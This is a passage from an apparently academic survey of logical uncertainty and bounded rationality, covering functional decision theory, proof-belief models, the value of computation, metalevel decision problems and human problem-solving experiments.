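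Other computations need links as well. The product 124 × 456 is 456 larger than 123 × 456, so a reasoner who learns that the larger product is 56,544 can subtract 456 to find the smaller one. If the graph has a logical node for each product but no arrow between them, it treats the products as independent, and learning one doesn't make the reasoner any less uncertain about the other.

Adding all the links would make the reasoner logically omniscient again, because exact rules connecting the logical node R to nodes for the products of single digits would turn R into an ordinary deterministic node.

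The graph should therefore contain only the links that the reasoner has noticed, and it should gain new ones as the reasoner thinks. Bayes' theorem gives a way to update on the observed value of a variable, but not on the realisation that two variables were connected all along.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this from the start. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* admits to "visible incompletenesses" in how to generate such graphs, including how to handle computations that depend on other computations, computations whose correlation is uncertain, and computations that reason about others abstractly without simulating them. In its defense, the post points out that older decision theories also take their causal structure as given, and that in philosophers' puzzles the story usually supplies it.

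### Proofs whose steps may be wrong

Exact links lead to omniscience, but a modeller can keep every link and make each one unreliable. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) uses this approach to study how people might come to believe a long proof. It starts from a puzzle that goes back to David Hume. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof with more than about 700 steps probably contains an error, yet mathematicians feel sure of much longer ones.

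The two researchers took 48 proofs written in Coq, a system in which a computer checks every step. The theorems ranged from Pythagoras's to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. They turned each proof into a graph, with a node for each claim and links to the claims it relies on. Most of the graphs had more than 10,000 nodes. They also made smaller graphs by hand of works by Euclid, Apollonius and Spinoza and of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using only the dependencies each author states.

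They then simulated a reader. At any moment the reader accepts or rejects each claim, and tends to revise a claim to agree with its neighbours. The probability of a whole pattern of acceptance t is

P(t) ∝ exp(β · Σ Jᵢⱼ tᵢ tⱼ),

where J picks out the linked pairs and β is the strength of a link. A strength of β corresponds to an error rate of 1/(1 + e^(2β)) per step. This is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, and not a Bayesian network. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time for which the reader accepts it. Influence runs forwards from premises to conclusions, and also backwards, since a believable conclusion lends support to the premises behind it. The simulation allows a different strength for each direction, and the reader starts with a mild inclination to believe.

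Belief jumped to near-certainty when the error rate fell to very roughly one step in ten. With errors in one step out of a hundred, average belief in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the proofs, and 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, with 12,407 nodes. A single chain of that many steps would have less than one chance in 10^54 of containing no error. Belief in the theorem stays high because its proof contains many paths. Influence fades along each path, but in a proof that keeps reusing the same claims, the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to make up for it. Wiles's proof reached only 94.1%, partly because a text for human readers leaves many of its links unstated.

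Proofs also fell into clusters of tightly linked claims. The simulated reader could become sure of one cluster while still doubting others, which would make a long proof easier to take in. Past a certain point, strengthening the backward reasoning overwhelmed the forward reasoning and lowered confidence in the theorem.

The study had no human participants, and Viteri and DeDeo present it as a model of how belief forms, not of when it is justified. They had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison, and they warn that a flawed proof might produce the same jump. The model does show that a graph of mathematical claims can support intermediate degrees of belief without requiring logical omniscience. But it represents doubt about whether each step is sound, like doubt about whether a calculator is faulty. The graph also comes from a finished proof, so a mathematician with an unproved conjecture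 doesn't have one.

### Choosing the output of one's own decision procedure

Yudkowsky introduced logical nodes to build a theory of choice. The theory's main test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

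Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. In the version based on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the agent models an action as an intervention, written do(·). It cuts the arrows into the action's node, sets that node to the chosen value, and recalculates only the nodes downstream. The contents of the closed box are not downstream of the action. Whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both boxes gains another $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so the closed box is usually empty and the agent leaves with $1,000.

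Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that works by running a copy of the agent, a software program called Andy. The experimenters copy Andy at seven in the morning, watch what the copy does, and fill the box accordingly. The original chooses at eight. Andy and the copy run the same computation, like two calculators working on the same sum. An onlooker who has read all of Andy's code but has not worked out his choice should therefore give the two choices a common logical parent. In timeless decision theory, Andy uses the same graph and decides by intervening on that parent.

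Functional decision theory is the later and more formal version. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the two rules side by side. If the agent makes no observations before it chooses, the causal theory picks the action a that maximises

E[V | do(ACT = a)],

and the functional theory picks the one that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities and G is its graph. FDT(P, G) is a node for the output of the decision procedure when it runs on P and G. The agent's model therefore includes a node for the result of the procedure that is using the model. This is not viciously circular, because the agent only needs a name for the result and can learn its value later.

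In Newcomb's problem, the node has arrows to both the action and the prediction. Setting it to "take one box" makes the closed box 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "take both" gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and the predictor, who can follow the same reasoning, has usually filled the closed box.

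Evidential decision theory, which favors whichever action would be the best news, also recommends taking one box. It differs from functional decision theory when a lesion in the arteries makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be bad news because it is evidence of the lesion, so the evidential agent abstains and gives up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. The functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision and the graph therefore has no arrow from the decision node to the lesion.

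The choice of which node to intervene on also matters. *Decision theory*, a post from September 2009, compares intervening on the agent's action, on its physical circuitry and on the output of its algorithm. An agent that intervenes on its circuitry also takes one box if the predictor has scanned that circuitry. But if it must decide whether to cooperate with a distant agent that runs the same algorithm and has never scanned anything, its circuitry has no physical effect on the other agent's choice. Only an agent that intervenes on its algorithm's output treats the two choices as linked.

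### Drawing the arrows

The recommendations depend entirely on the arrows, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical arrows, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An experimenter finds causal arrows by changing one thing, such as wetting a pavement, and seeing what else changes. Nobody can make 123 × 456 equal 56,086 instead of 56,088, so experiments can't reveal logical arrows in the same way.

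The products 123 × 456 and 124 × 456 show why the direction of an arrow matters. If the arrow runs from the first to the second, setting the first to 56,086 changes the second to 56,542. If it runs the other way, the second stays at 56,544. The two graphs can represent the same beliefs, since a reasoner can infer either product from the other. But they imply different results for interventions, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either graph.

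Even finding all the copies of an agent is hard. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* how an agent can recognise its own algorithm if someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output, so a modeller can settle the question only in particular cases.

Algorithms that are only partly alike are also hard to model. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent does whatever the agent does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise. With an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, and a random node for the exceptions, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 =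 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the probability of a match is above 75%. The calculation is easy because we are given both the 80% and the fact that the opponent's move depends on the agent's. Neither is given for an opponent who has a rough mental model of the agent, or who has come to similar conclusions independently.

Yudkowsky offers some guidance for these cases. A fast computation can match a slow one, as when the young Gauss worked out that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. A predictor could also simulate Andy in a million rooms with slightly different wall colours. If 99.9% of the copies take one box, it can predict with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will too. This gives a reasonable probability for the prediction, but it does not determine how much of that agreement should remain when Andy considers choosing differently, and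 we need that number to model an intervention.

### Supposing that a computation came out differently

To compare its options, a deterministic agent has to consider what would happen if its algorithm gave an output it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein called these suppositions logical counterfactuals and wrote that no fully satisfactory account of them existed. It is unclear which laws of logic should fail in the imagined case, or how the failure should affect other algorithms.

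They also considered doing without the graph. The environment is a program, so an agent could search for proofs in Peano arithmetic of statements of the form "if my algorithm outputs this action, this outcome follows". It would start with the best outcome and take the first action for which it finds a proof. Any copies of the agent would then appear in the proofs without anyone having to identify them. The method is more a definition than a program, because running it would require an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. It also needs a provable outcome, and there may not be one in a world with real randomness.

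False premises also cause errors here. Suppose "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1, and a program always outputs "low". Arithmetic proves that the program does not output "medium". A falsehood implies everything, so arithmetic also proves that if the program outputs "medium", it gets 3. A search that tries "medium" before "high" will return "medium" as the best choice. An agent that uses the full search on itself avoids this error, because if it could prove that it would not take some action, it would take that action, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Proofs about their own behaviour can still mislead other designs, as in the five-and-ten problem.

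The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) presents the criticisms he made as a journal referee for Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One is that there is no good model of supposing something mathematically impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept anything that follows from the false assumption. By that reasoning, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

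Surgery on a graph avoids this explosion because the agent cuts the arrows into the node and follows only those that lead out, which leaves out the mathematics that contradicts the supposition. Schwarz also objects that the agent's imagined beliefs are no longer coherent. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while it supposes a different output, but those axioms imply that the output is not different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of James Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, applies to their theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherence.

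Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output of functional decision theory for one problem changes its output for others. If it does, the agent may choose an action because of its benefits in another problem. A further example shows the effect of a node with many descendants. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and his choice cannot change that. Schwarz would prefer the agent to suppose only that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given action, a supposition that involves no mathematical impossibility.

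In the comments, one reader argued in 2019 that the cases in which functional agents do worse are logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never have put them there. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are reliable but sometimes wrong, so the cases can occur. Another reader relayed the argument that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real one. These exchanges were about whether the theory gives good advice, and did not settle how to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition.

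Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that this difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's own output. The comparison with mathematicians is strongest when the agent has no idea what it will decide. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a functional agent facing Newcomb's problem is almost certain that it will take one box, and it must still work out what would happen if it took two.

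## Treating a computation as an observation that costs something

A logical node lets a graph represent uncertainty about the value of 123 × 456. But the graph does not include the option of doing the multiplication, or a way to decide whether the answer is worth the effort. In 1967 Savage asked whether probability theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes. A year later James Matheson, who later co-authored the paper that introduced influence diagrams, suggested valuing a computation the way decision analysts value an experiment. An oil company can estimate how much a geological survey would improve its choice of where to drill, and should buy the survey if it costs less than that improvement is worth. A calculation can also improve a choice, so its expected benefit can be weighed against the time it takes.

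*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Matheson borrowed the idea from Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information. Good proposed it independently in 1968 as a way for a chess program to decide which lines of play to examine.

### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent can take a safe option that pays 0.5, or a bet that pays 1 if a remote digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. The agent has not computed the digit and gives each answer a probability of one half, so the two options look equally good. If it computes the digit first, it can take the bet when the digit is even and the safe option when it is odd, for an expected payoff of

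0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

Computing raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, so it is worth doing at any cost below 0.25. The value of computation is this expected improvement minus the cost. If the calculation costs 0.1, its value is 0.15.

The improvement depends on what the agent already believes. An agent that is 90% sure the digit is even would take the bet anyway, and the calculation would save it from a mistake one time in ten, so the improvement is only 0.05. For a coherent agent the improvement is always zero, because it is certain of the digit from the start. A quick method that is right 90% of the time would still be worth up to 0.2 to an agent that starts out 50% sure the digit is even.

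A useful calculation can seem worthless to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the calculation has two stages, each costing 0.05, and the digit is even if the two intermediate results match. After the first stage, the agent still gives "even" a probability of one half, so the first stage alone doesn't improve the decision. Together, the two stages raise the decision's expected value by 0.25 and cost 0.1.

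In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz and others at Stanford applied these ideas to Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) describes the resulting system, Protos, which handled decisions in emergency and intensive-care medicine, where a delay can harm the patient. Protos kept upper and lower bounds on the probability on which a decision depended, and narrowed them as it computed. It also used the past performance of its inference method to estimate how much the bounds would narrow with more computing. When the expected benefit of more computing no longer outweighed the harm from delay, it stopped and recommended an action.

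Protos therefore assigned probabilities to what its own inference would compute. The network's tables cannot represent these probabilities, so Protos kept them in a second layer outside the network. Gregory Cooper, who proved that exact inference is NP-hard, was one of Horvitz's co-authors on this work.

### Choosing what to compute next

An agent can usually choose among many computations, and the result of one may affect which it should run next. Hay and colleagues define this metalevel decision problem as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent always sees the state. Its parts are as follows.

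- A state is the list of results so far, e₁, …, eₙ. The list starts empty.
- An action is either to run one of the available computations or to stop and choose an option in the outside world.
- Running a computation E adds its result to the list. The result is e with probability P(E = e | e₁, …, eₙ).
- Each computation has a reward of −c, its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the option that looks best given the results on the list.

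The best policy maximises the expected utility of the final choice minus c times the number of computations, N. Hay and colleagues proved that under this policy

E[N] ≤ (1/c) · (E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ E[Uᵢ]),

where Uᵢ is the utility of option i. The difference in brackets is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would do if it knew every utility before choosing. An agent that exceeded the bound would be spending more on computing, on average, than complete knowledge could be worth to it.

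The coin game has the same structure, with looks at the screen in place of computations. Knowing how the coin fell would be worth a dollar to the player, and a look costs 10 cents, so the best plan can take at most 10 looks on average, and it actually takes about 2.4. But no fixed number of looks is always enough, because each pair of looks has an 18% chance of leaving the player back at the start. A very unlucky player could spend more than a dollar on looks and still be right to pay for another, since the money already spent is gone. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that an agent can be right to spend more on deciding than the decision is worth.

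In other problems there is a firm limit. Suppose one option succeeds with a known probability λ, and another succeeds at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Success is worth 1 and failure nothing. For a cost of c the agent can simulate the second option, and each simulation succeeds at the unknown rate. After n simulations, one more can improve the decision by at most

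λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3).

This shrinks as n grows because each new result moves the estimated rate by less. The first simulation moves the estimate from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. If λ is 0.5, that improves the decision by 0.083, while the 23rd would improve it by at most 0.01. Once the improvement is no greater than the cost, the same is true of all later simulations, so looking further ahead gives no reason to continue. The best policy therefore never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the limit is 22.

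The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options, so giving each computation a fixed score can't always rank them correctly. In another of their examples, option A pays 1.5 or −1.5 and option B pays 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances in each case, and the agent can find out either payoff for 0.2. If a third option pays nothing, the agent should investigate A first. B has the higher average payoff, so the agent would choose it by default, and even learning that B pays only 0.25 would leave no clearly better choice. If the third option pays a certain 1, the agent should investigate B first, because it can fall back on the third option if B turns out badly.

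Hay and colleagues tested approximations to the best policy in a program that plays Go on a 9 × 9 board. Go programs choose moves by simulating many games. UCT, a common method for choosing the simulations, comes from the theory of slot machines, in which every trial wins or loses real money. A simulated move uses only computing time, so it can make sense to simulate a move that looks bad. With 10,000 simulations per move, a version of the program that estimated the value of each simulation won 64% of its games against the version that used UCT.

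### The digit as a hidden state

The digit problem can also be written as a POMDP. The hidden state is whether the digit is even or odd, and the agent initially assigns 50% probability to each. Taking the bet or the safe option ends the problem. Computing costs c, leaves the state unchanged, and produces an observation that always matches it. The ordinary belief update then moves the agent's probability that the digit is even from 50% to either 0% or 100%.

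In the earlier POMDP with the pocket calculator, the modeller wrote multiplication into the transition probabilities. Here the modeller instead makes the answer to the arithmetic part of the hidden state. The standard models can therefore represent logical uncertainty about any computation whose possible results a modeller can list and assign probabilities to.

But the model no longer distinguishes computing an answer from observing a fact. The same POMDP describes a coin under a cup that costs c to lift. When the POMDP describes a computation, one of its two hidden states is also mathematically impossible, like the world in which 123 × 456 is 56,086. Neither problem matters much for one decision about a single digit, since the agent only needs to know the value of the answer and the cost of computing it. Both matter more when the agent has many related computations, because the modeller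 then has to decide which of them to link, as with logical nodes.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a general form of the problem that covers many kinds of search. There is a hidden environment Θ and a history H of the computations so far and their results. Each computation has its own cost, and the probabilities of its results depend on Θ and H. Some computations become available only after others, as when a chess program has to generate a position before it can examine the replies to it. Let R(H) be the expected loss if the agent stops and makes the best choice it can, and let k(a, H) be the cost of computation a. The lowest total loss the agent can expect is then

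V(H) = min { R(H), minₐ [ k(a, H) + E[V(H, a, Y)] ] },

where Y is the result that a will give. The agent compares stopping now with running each available computation and continuing in the best way afterwards. Tuisov notes that the underlying problem need not involve chance at all. In a search whose rules are fully known, the probabilities describe only what a limited algorithm has not worked out.

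Tuisov also shows that the most informative computation is not always the best one to run. Suppose an agent must guess two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a wrong guess costs a cent. The second is 1 only a tenth of the time, but a wrong guess costs a dollar. Computing the first bit removes more uncertainty (1 bit of information, against 0.47 for the second), but it saves half a cent on average, while computing the second saves ten cents. Information and value coincide if the agent must state probabilities and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For most other decisions, they can differ by any factor.

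### Belief in a theorem before the search is over

A single calculation settles the digit. A long search for a proof may give no answer for hours, but its progress can still be evidence. Horvitz and Klein studied a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by looking for a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Finding one shows that the conclusion does not follow, and searching every possibility without finding one shows that it does.

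Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows, and let S be the fact that the program has searched a certain share of the possibilities without finding a counterexample. If w is true, S is certain, because there is nothing to find. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w | S) = P(w) / [P(w) + P(S | not w) · (1 − P(w))].

The conclusion followed in 30% of 750 randomly generated problems, so P(w) is 0.3. In about a fifth of the others, the program had found no counterexample after 40% of the search. If it has found none by that point, the probability that the conclusion follows is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7), or 0.68. The program found counterexamples sooner when it first sorted the parts of the problem into a better order. Only 8% of the false claims then had no counterexample after 40% of the search, so finding none by that point raised the probability to 0.84.

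An agent can act on these numbers before the search finishes. Suppose it can choose between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if w is true and 0 otherwise. It should prefer the sure payoff at the start and the bet after 40% of the search. Finishing the search from that point would raise its expected payoff by another 0.16, so it should finish if the remaining work costs less than that.

Here the model learns about a logical claim by Bayes' theorem, which a coherent reasoner cannot do. This works because the model leaves out the content of the particular premises. The program's user knows the premises, and in principle they determine how the search will go, but the model treats the problem as a random draw from the batch of 750. The 0.68 is the share of problems still unsolved after this long in which the conclusion follows.

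The experiment was also very small, with problems that used only four propositional symbols, so a 16-row truth table would have settled each one. Horvitz and Klein expected trouble in extending the method to first-order logic, where the space of possibilities can keep growing during the search. When it does, the program can't calculate what fraction of the search it has completed.

### Predicting how long a solver will take

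In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2001), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues learned Bayesian networks that predict a program's running time. Their test problem was to complete a 34-by-34 grid so that each of 34 symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. They gave grids with 380 blank cells to a solver designed for these puzzles, and grids with 410 to a general-purpose solver. A solver fills in the cells it can deduce, guesses when it gets stuck, and backs up when a guess leads to a contradiction. Some of its choices are random and are determined by a number called the random seed, so two runs on the same puzzle with different seeds can take very different amounts of time.

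Once the seed is fixed, the run is deterministic, so someone who knows the puzzle, the solver and the seed can have only logical uncertainty about how long it will take.

The researchers recorded the solver's behaviour over its first 1,000 choice points, where it has to guess. For the solver designed for these puzzles, they summarised 18 features, including how deep the search had gone and how evenly the blank cells were spread, in 135 variables. They left out runs that finished before reaching 1,000 choice points and labelled the rest "short" or "long" according to whether they took less or more time than the median. They trained the network on 4,000 runs, tested it on another 1,000, and compared it with a baseline that used only the overall frequency of short and long runs.

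| Solver | Runs | Learned network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for these puzzles | One puzzle, many seeds | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| Designed for these puzzles | Many puzzles | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| General-purpose | One puzzle, many seeds | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| General-purpose | Many puzzles | 71.5% | 52.6% |

The 96.3% was unusually good. On ten more single puzzles of the same kind, the networks averaged 81.2%, against 49.7% for the baseline. The general-purpose solver's runs were harder to predict, perhaps because it had fewer features that reflected the structure of the puzzle. Even so, these ordinary Bayesian networks give useful intermediate probabilities about the course of a known computation, because their variables describe the run from the outside rather than step by step.

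A prediction is useful if the solver can act on it, for example by abandoning a run that looks likely to be long and starting again with a new seed. Horvitz and colleagues calculated that the best fixed time limit would solve their first puzzle in an expected 38,000 steps. Watching each run for 1,000 steps and restarting the unpromising ones would reduce that to 27,000, and they expected a better choice of limits to reduce the number much further.

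The following year, Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Restart Policies*, worked out the best restart rules of this kind and also tested them on graph colouring and delivery planning. They showed that the right rule depends on the source of the uncertainty. If every run takes either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability, depending on the seed, a solver should restart after 10 steps, which reduces the expected total from 55 steps to 20. If the puzzle itself determines whether all its runs take 10 steps or 100, a solver that restarts after 10 steps could do so forever. In that case, a run that hasn't finished after 10 steps is evidence that the puzzle is hard, so the solver should carry on.

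### Where the probabilities come from

All of these models need someone to supply probabilities for results that nobody has computed yet. Tuisov lists this as a limitation and warns that a poor model can rank the computations wrongly. The agent may never discover the error. If the agent in the digit problem starts out only 2% confident that the digit is even, the calculation seems to improve its decision by just 0.01. This is less than the calculation's cost of 0.02, so the agent skips it, takes the safe option, and learns nothing that could correct the 2%.

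An agent can learn the probabilities from experience, as in the studies of theorem proving and running times, if it has enough past problems that resemble the new one. A designer of delivery schedules has them, but a mathematician in 2016 who wanted a probability for the Riemann hypothesis did not have hundreds of similar conjectures with known answers. A modeller can instead build a prior from general assumptions, for example by assuming that a function is smooth when estimating its integral.

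Even a well-calibrated model covers only one family of questions. The network that predicts running times for one kind of puzzle has no variable for whether a given number is prime. An agent could keep a separate model for each kind of computation, but the models might give conflicting probabilities to logically connected claims, and none of them includes a rule for reconciling the others. Logical induction addresses this problem with a single process that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language.

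### Games in which thinking has a price

Economists and computer scientists have also added the cost of computation to game theory. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game in which the player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so under it the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is, but most people would pass if the number were long enough.

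In Halpern and Pass's version, a player chooses a program instead of an action. The payoff depends on the program's output and its complexity, which can mean its running time, memory use or length. If testing the number costs more than the extra dollar, the best program always passes without testing it.

In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same framework to individual decisions. To represent a player who doesn't know whether a number is prime, they use impossible states like those of Hintikka and Lipman, including states in which a composite number counts as prime. The player may also have false beliefs about how long a program will run, although that is a mathematical fact too.

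These states let us calculate the value of a hint. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, its combination has 40 binary digits, and a player has time to try about a million combinations (2^20). Without help, the player has about a one in a million chance of opening the safe, which is worth 95 cents. If the player learns the first 20 digits, there is time to try all the remaining combinations, so the hint is worth almost the full $1,000,000. The usual calculation of the value of information gives the hint no value, because knowing half the combination does not change the probability of any particular secret. The influence diagram of the six-digit lock failed in a similar way.

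A game can lose its equilibrium when players are penalised for computation. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone) is for both players to choose at random. Now suppose a player loses 2 points for using a program that randomises and 1 point for using any other program. A player who is choosing at random could switch to a fixed move that does at least as well against the opponent and lose one point less. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by changing to another. The game therefore has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria do exist under natural conditions, such as when randomising adds no penalty.

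The framework can also explain why people often cooperate in experiments when they play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, even though under standard theory they should defect in every round. Suppose both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move. One of them could gain by defecting in the final round, but would have to keep count of the rounds to do so. If future payoffs count for somewhat less than present ones and the game is long enough, even a small penalty for using memory outweighs this gain.

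Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this kind of explanation can account for almost any strategy if the cost of switching to another is set high enough. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a burden, and that experiments can test particular costs. For example, if players behave differently when they can see a counter of the remaining rounds, that would suggest that remembering the number has a cost.

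### Deciding how to decide

A metalevel policy specifies which computation an agent should run, but the policy must itself be computed. Halpern and Pass state that they do not count the effort players spend working out which program is best. If that effort does count, the agent should first decide how much of it to spend, and making that decision takes effort too. Lipman named a 1991 paper after this regress, *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*.

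The exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might do afterwards, and Tuisov writes that finding the best allocation of computing is generally as hard as the original search problem. An agent that solved this metalevel problem exactly could use far more computing to choose its computations than to run them. The theory drops the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient and never needs to compute, but it still assumes that the agent is omniscient about which computations to choose.

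Most practical systems stop the regress with a simple rule. Protos, for example, used approximate methods to estimate whether to continue. The most common rule is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this one-step rule leads to another computation, so does the best policy. The rule can still stop too early, as it does in the two-stage calculation of the digit.

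Learning offers another way out. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She has time for only some of the simulations that would estimate the damage to each city. Their method estimates the value of a simulation by mixing quantities that are easier to calculate:

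value ≈ w₁ · (benefit if this is the last computation) + w₂ · (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ · (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ · cost.

The first of these benefits is usually an underestimate and the second an overestimate, so the true value should lie between them. Training on many problems beforehand finds the weights that work best. The researchers tested the method on a simple problem about when to stop deliberating, where they could calculate the best policy exactly. The learned policy came within about 5% of it at every cost they tried, and beat the one-step rule by 20% on average. In the tornado problem, the method was still worthwhile after they counted the time it spent choosing simulations.

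The practice also takes computing time, and a designer has to decide how much of it to do. It is worthwhile only if the agent will face enough similar problems to justify that time. This makes it a good answer to the regress for an agent that makes the same kind of decision every day, but less help with a question that comes up once.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress in their 1995 theory of bounded optimality by asking which program an agent should have, given its machine and the environments it will face. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in those environments. Any thinking about what to think about is part of the program and takes time on the machine, so the program's expected utility already accounts for that time. The agent runs its program and does not need to justify each step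 by a further calculation.

This definition gives a coherent ideal for limited agents, but somebody still has to find the program. A designer may have more time and a larger computer than the agent will, but an agent trying to improve its own program has no such advantage.

The definition also depends on which problems the program must handle. Halpern and Pass describe a player who will receive one of 2^100 large odd numbers and must choose a program to judge whether it is prime before seeing it. If testing takes too much computation to be worthwhile, the best program always declines to answer. But if we fix the number in advance and it happens to be prime, the best program prints "prime" without calculating anything. For any single known question, the best program in this sense already contains the answer, which amounts to logical omniscience about that question.

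The definition is therefore useful only for a range of problems, and the designer has to specify how likely each of them is. The definition also evaluates a program only by how well it acts. A bounded-optimal program might contain no probabilities, so the theory does not directly specify how strongly a limited reasoner should believe an unproved statement.

### People and hard problems

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that it is a mistake to model people's uncertainty about an unsolved problem in the same way as their uncertainty about a coin toss. Their example is a knapsack problem with ten items, in which one must choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit of 265. Taking items in descending order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit gives a total value of 322. The best selection,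 which uses only three items, is worth 375.

They imagine someone who tries random selections of items and gradually adjusts the probability that each item belongs in the best selection. After 30 tries, the probabilities are still fluctuating. If the same person were learning about the payoffs of ten securities from noisy signals, 30 rounds would be enough to separate the good ones from the bad. There are only 82 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing more fits, so listing them would find the answer in at most 82 steps. Random sampling would take 82 tries on average and could take many more, because it can repeat selections.

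This is a strong objection to random sampling, but a weaker one to the use of probability. The metalevel decision problem doesn't require an agent to sample at random. Listing the possibilities is also a sequence of computations, and an agent that compared the two methods by their expected benefit would choose the list. The probabilities in the example also come from a rule of thumb that averages the results of the samples, and an agent with a better model of the problem would learn more from each try. Bossaerts and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. They point out that theories in which the brain allocates its own effort optimally often require it to solve problems as intractable as the ones it started with, which is the regress again.

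In the experiments they review, people's success depended heavily on how much computation a problem needed. Participants had up to five minutes to solve a knapsack problem with 10 to 12 items. The researchers measured difficulty by how many items one had to choose by trial and error before the simple rule of adding items in order of value per weight would complete the best selection. When the rule worked on its own, about 77% of participants found the best selection. When four items had to be chosen first, only about 7% did. People put more effort into the harder problems, though they rarely used all their time. Their first choices often followed the simple rule, and many participants then revised those choices in ways that resembled a systematic search.

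People were therefore not sampling at random, and they adjusted their effort to the difficulty of the problem, as we would expect from the theory of metalevel decisions. But these experiments measured how well people solve problems, not how they value bets on the solutions. A direct test would be to offer people two bets they think equally likely to pay, one on a coin and one on an unsolved problem, and see whether they prefer one.

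## Approximate inference as the belief of a limited reasoner

An agent needs probabilities for a computation's output before it can decide whether the computation is worth running, and approximate calculation is one source of them. When an exact calculation would take too long, people run a shorter one. The rough answer, together with an estimate of its error, amounts to a belief about the exact result. Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. Probabilistic numerics puts an ordinary probability distribution on the unknown result and follows the axioms of probability throughout. Methods from the study of hard combinatorial problems keep the rules of the problem but give up the joint distribution, and require only that beliefs pass every check of a limited size.

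### An error bar for pi

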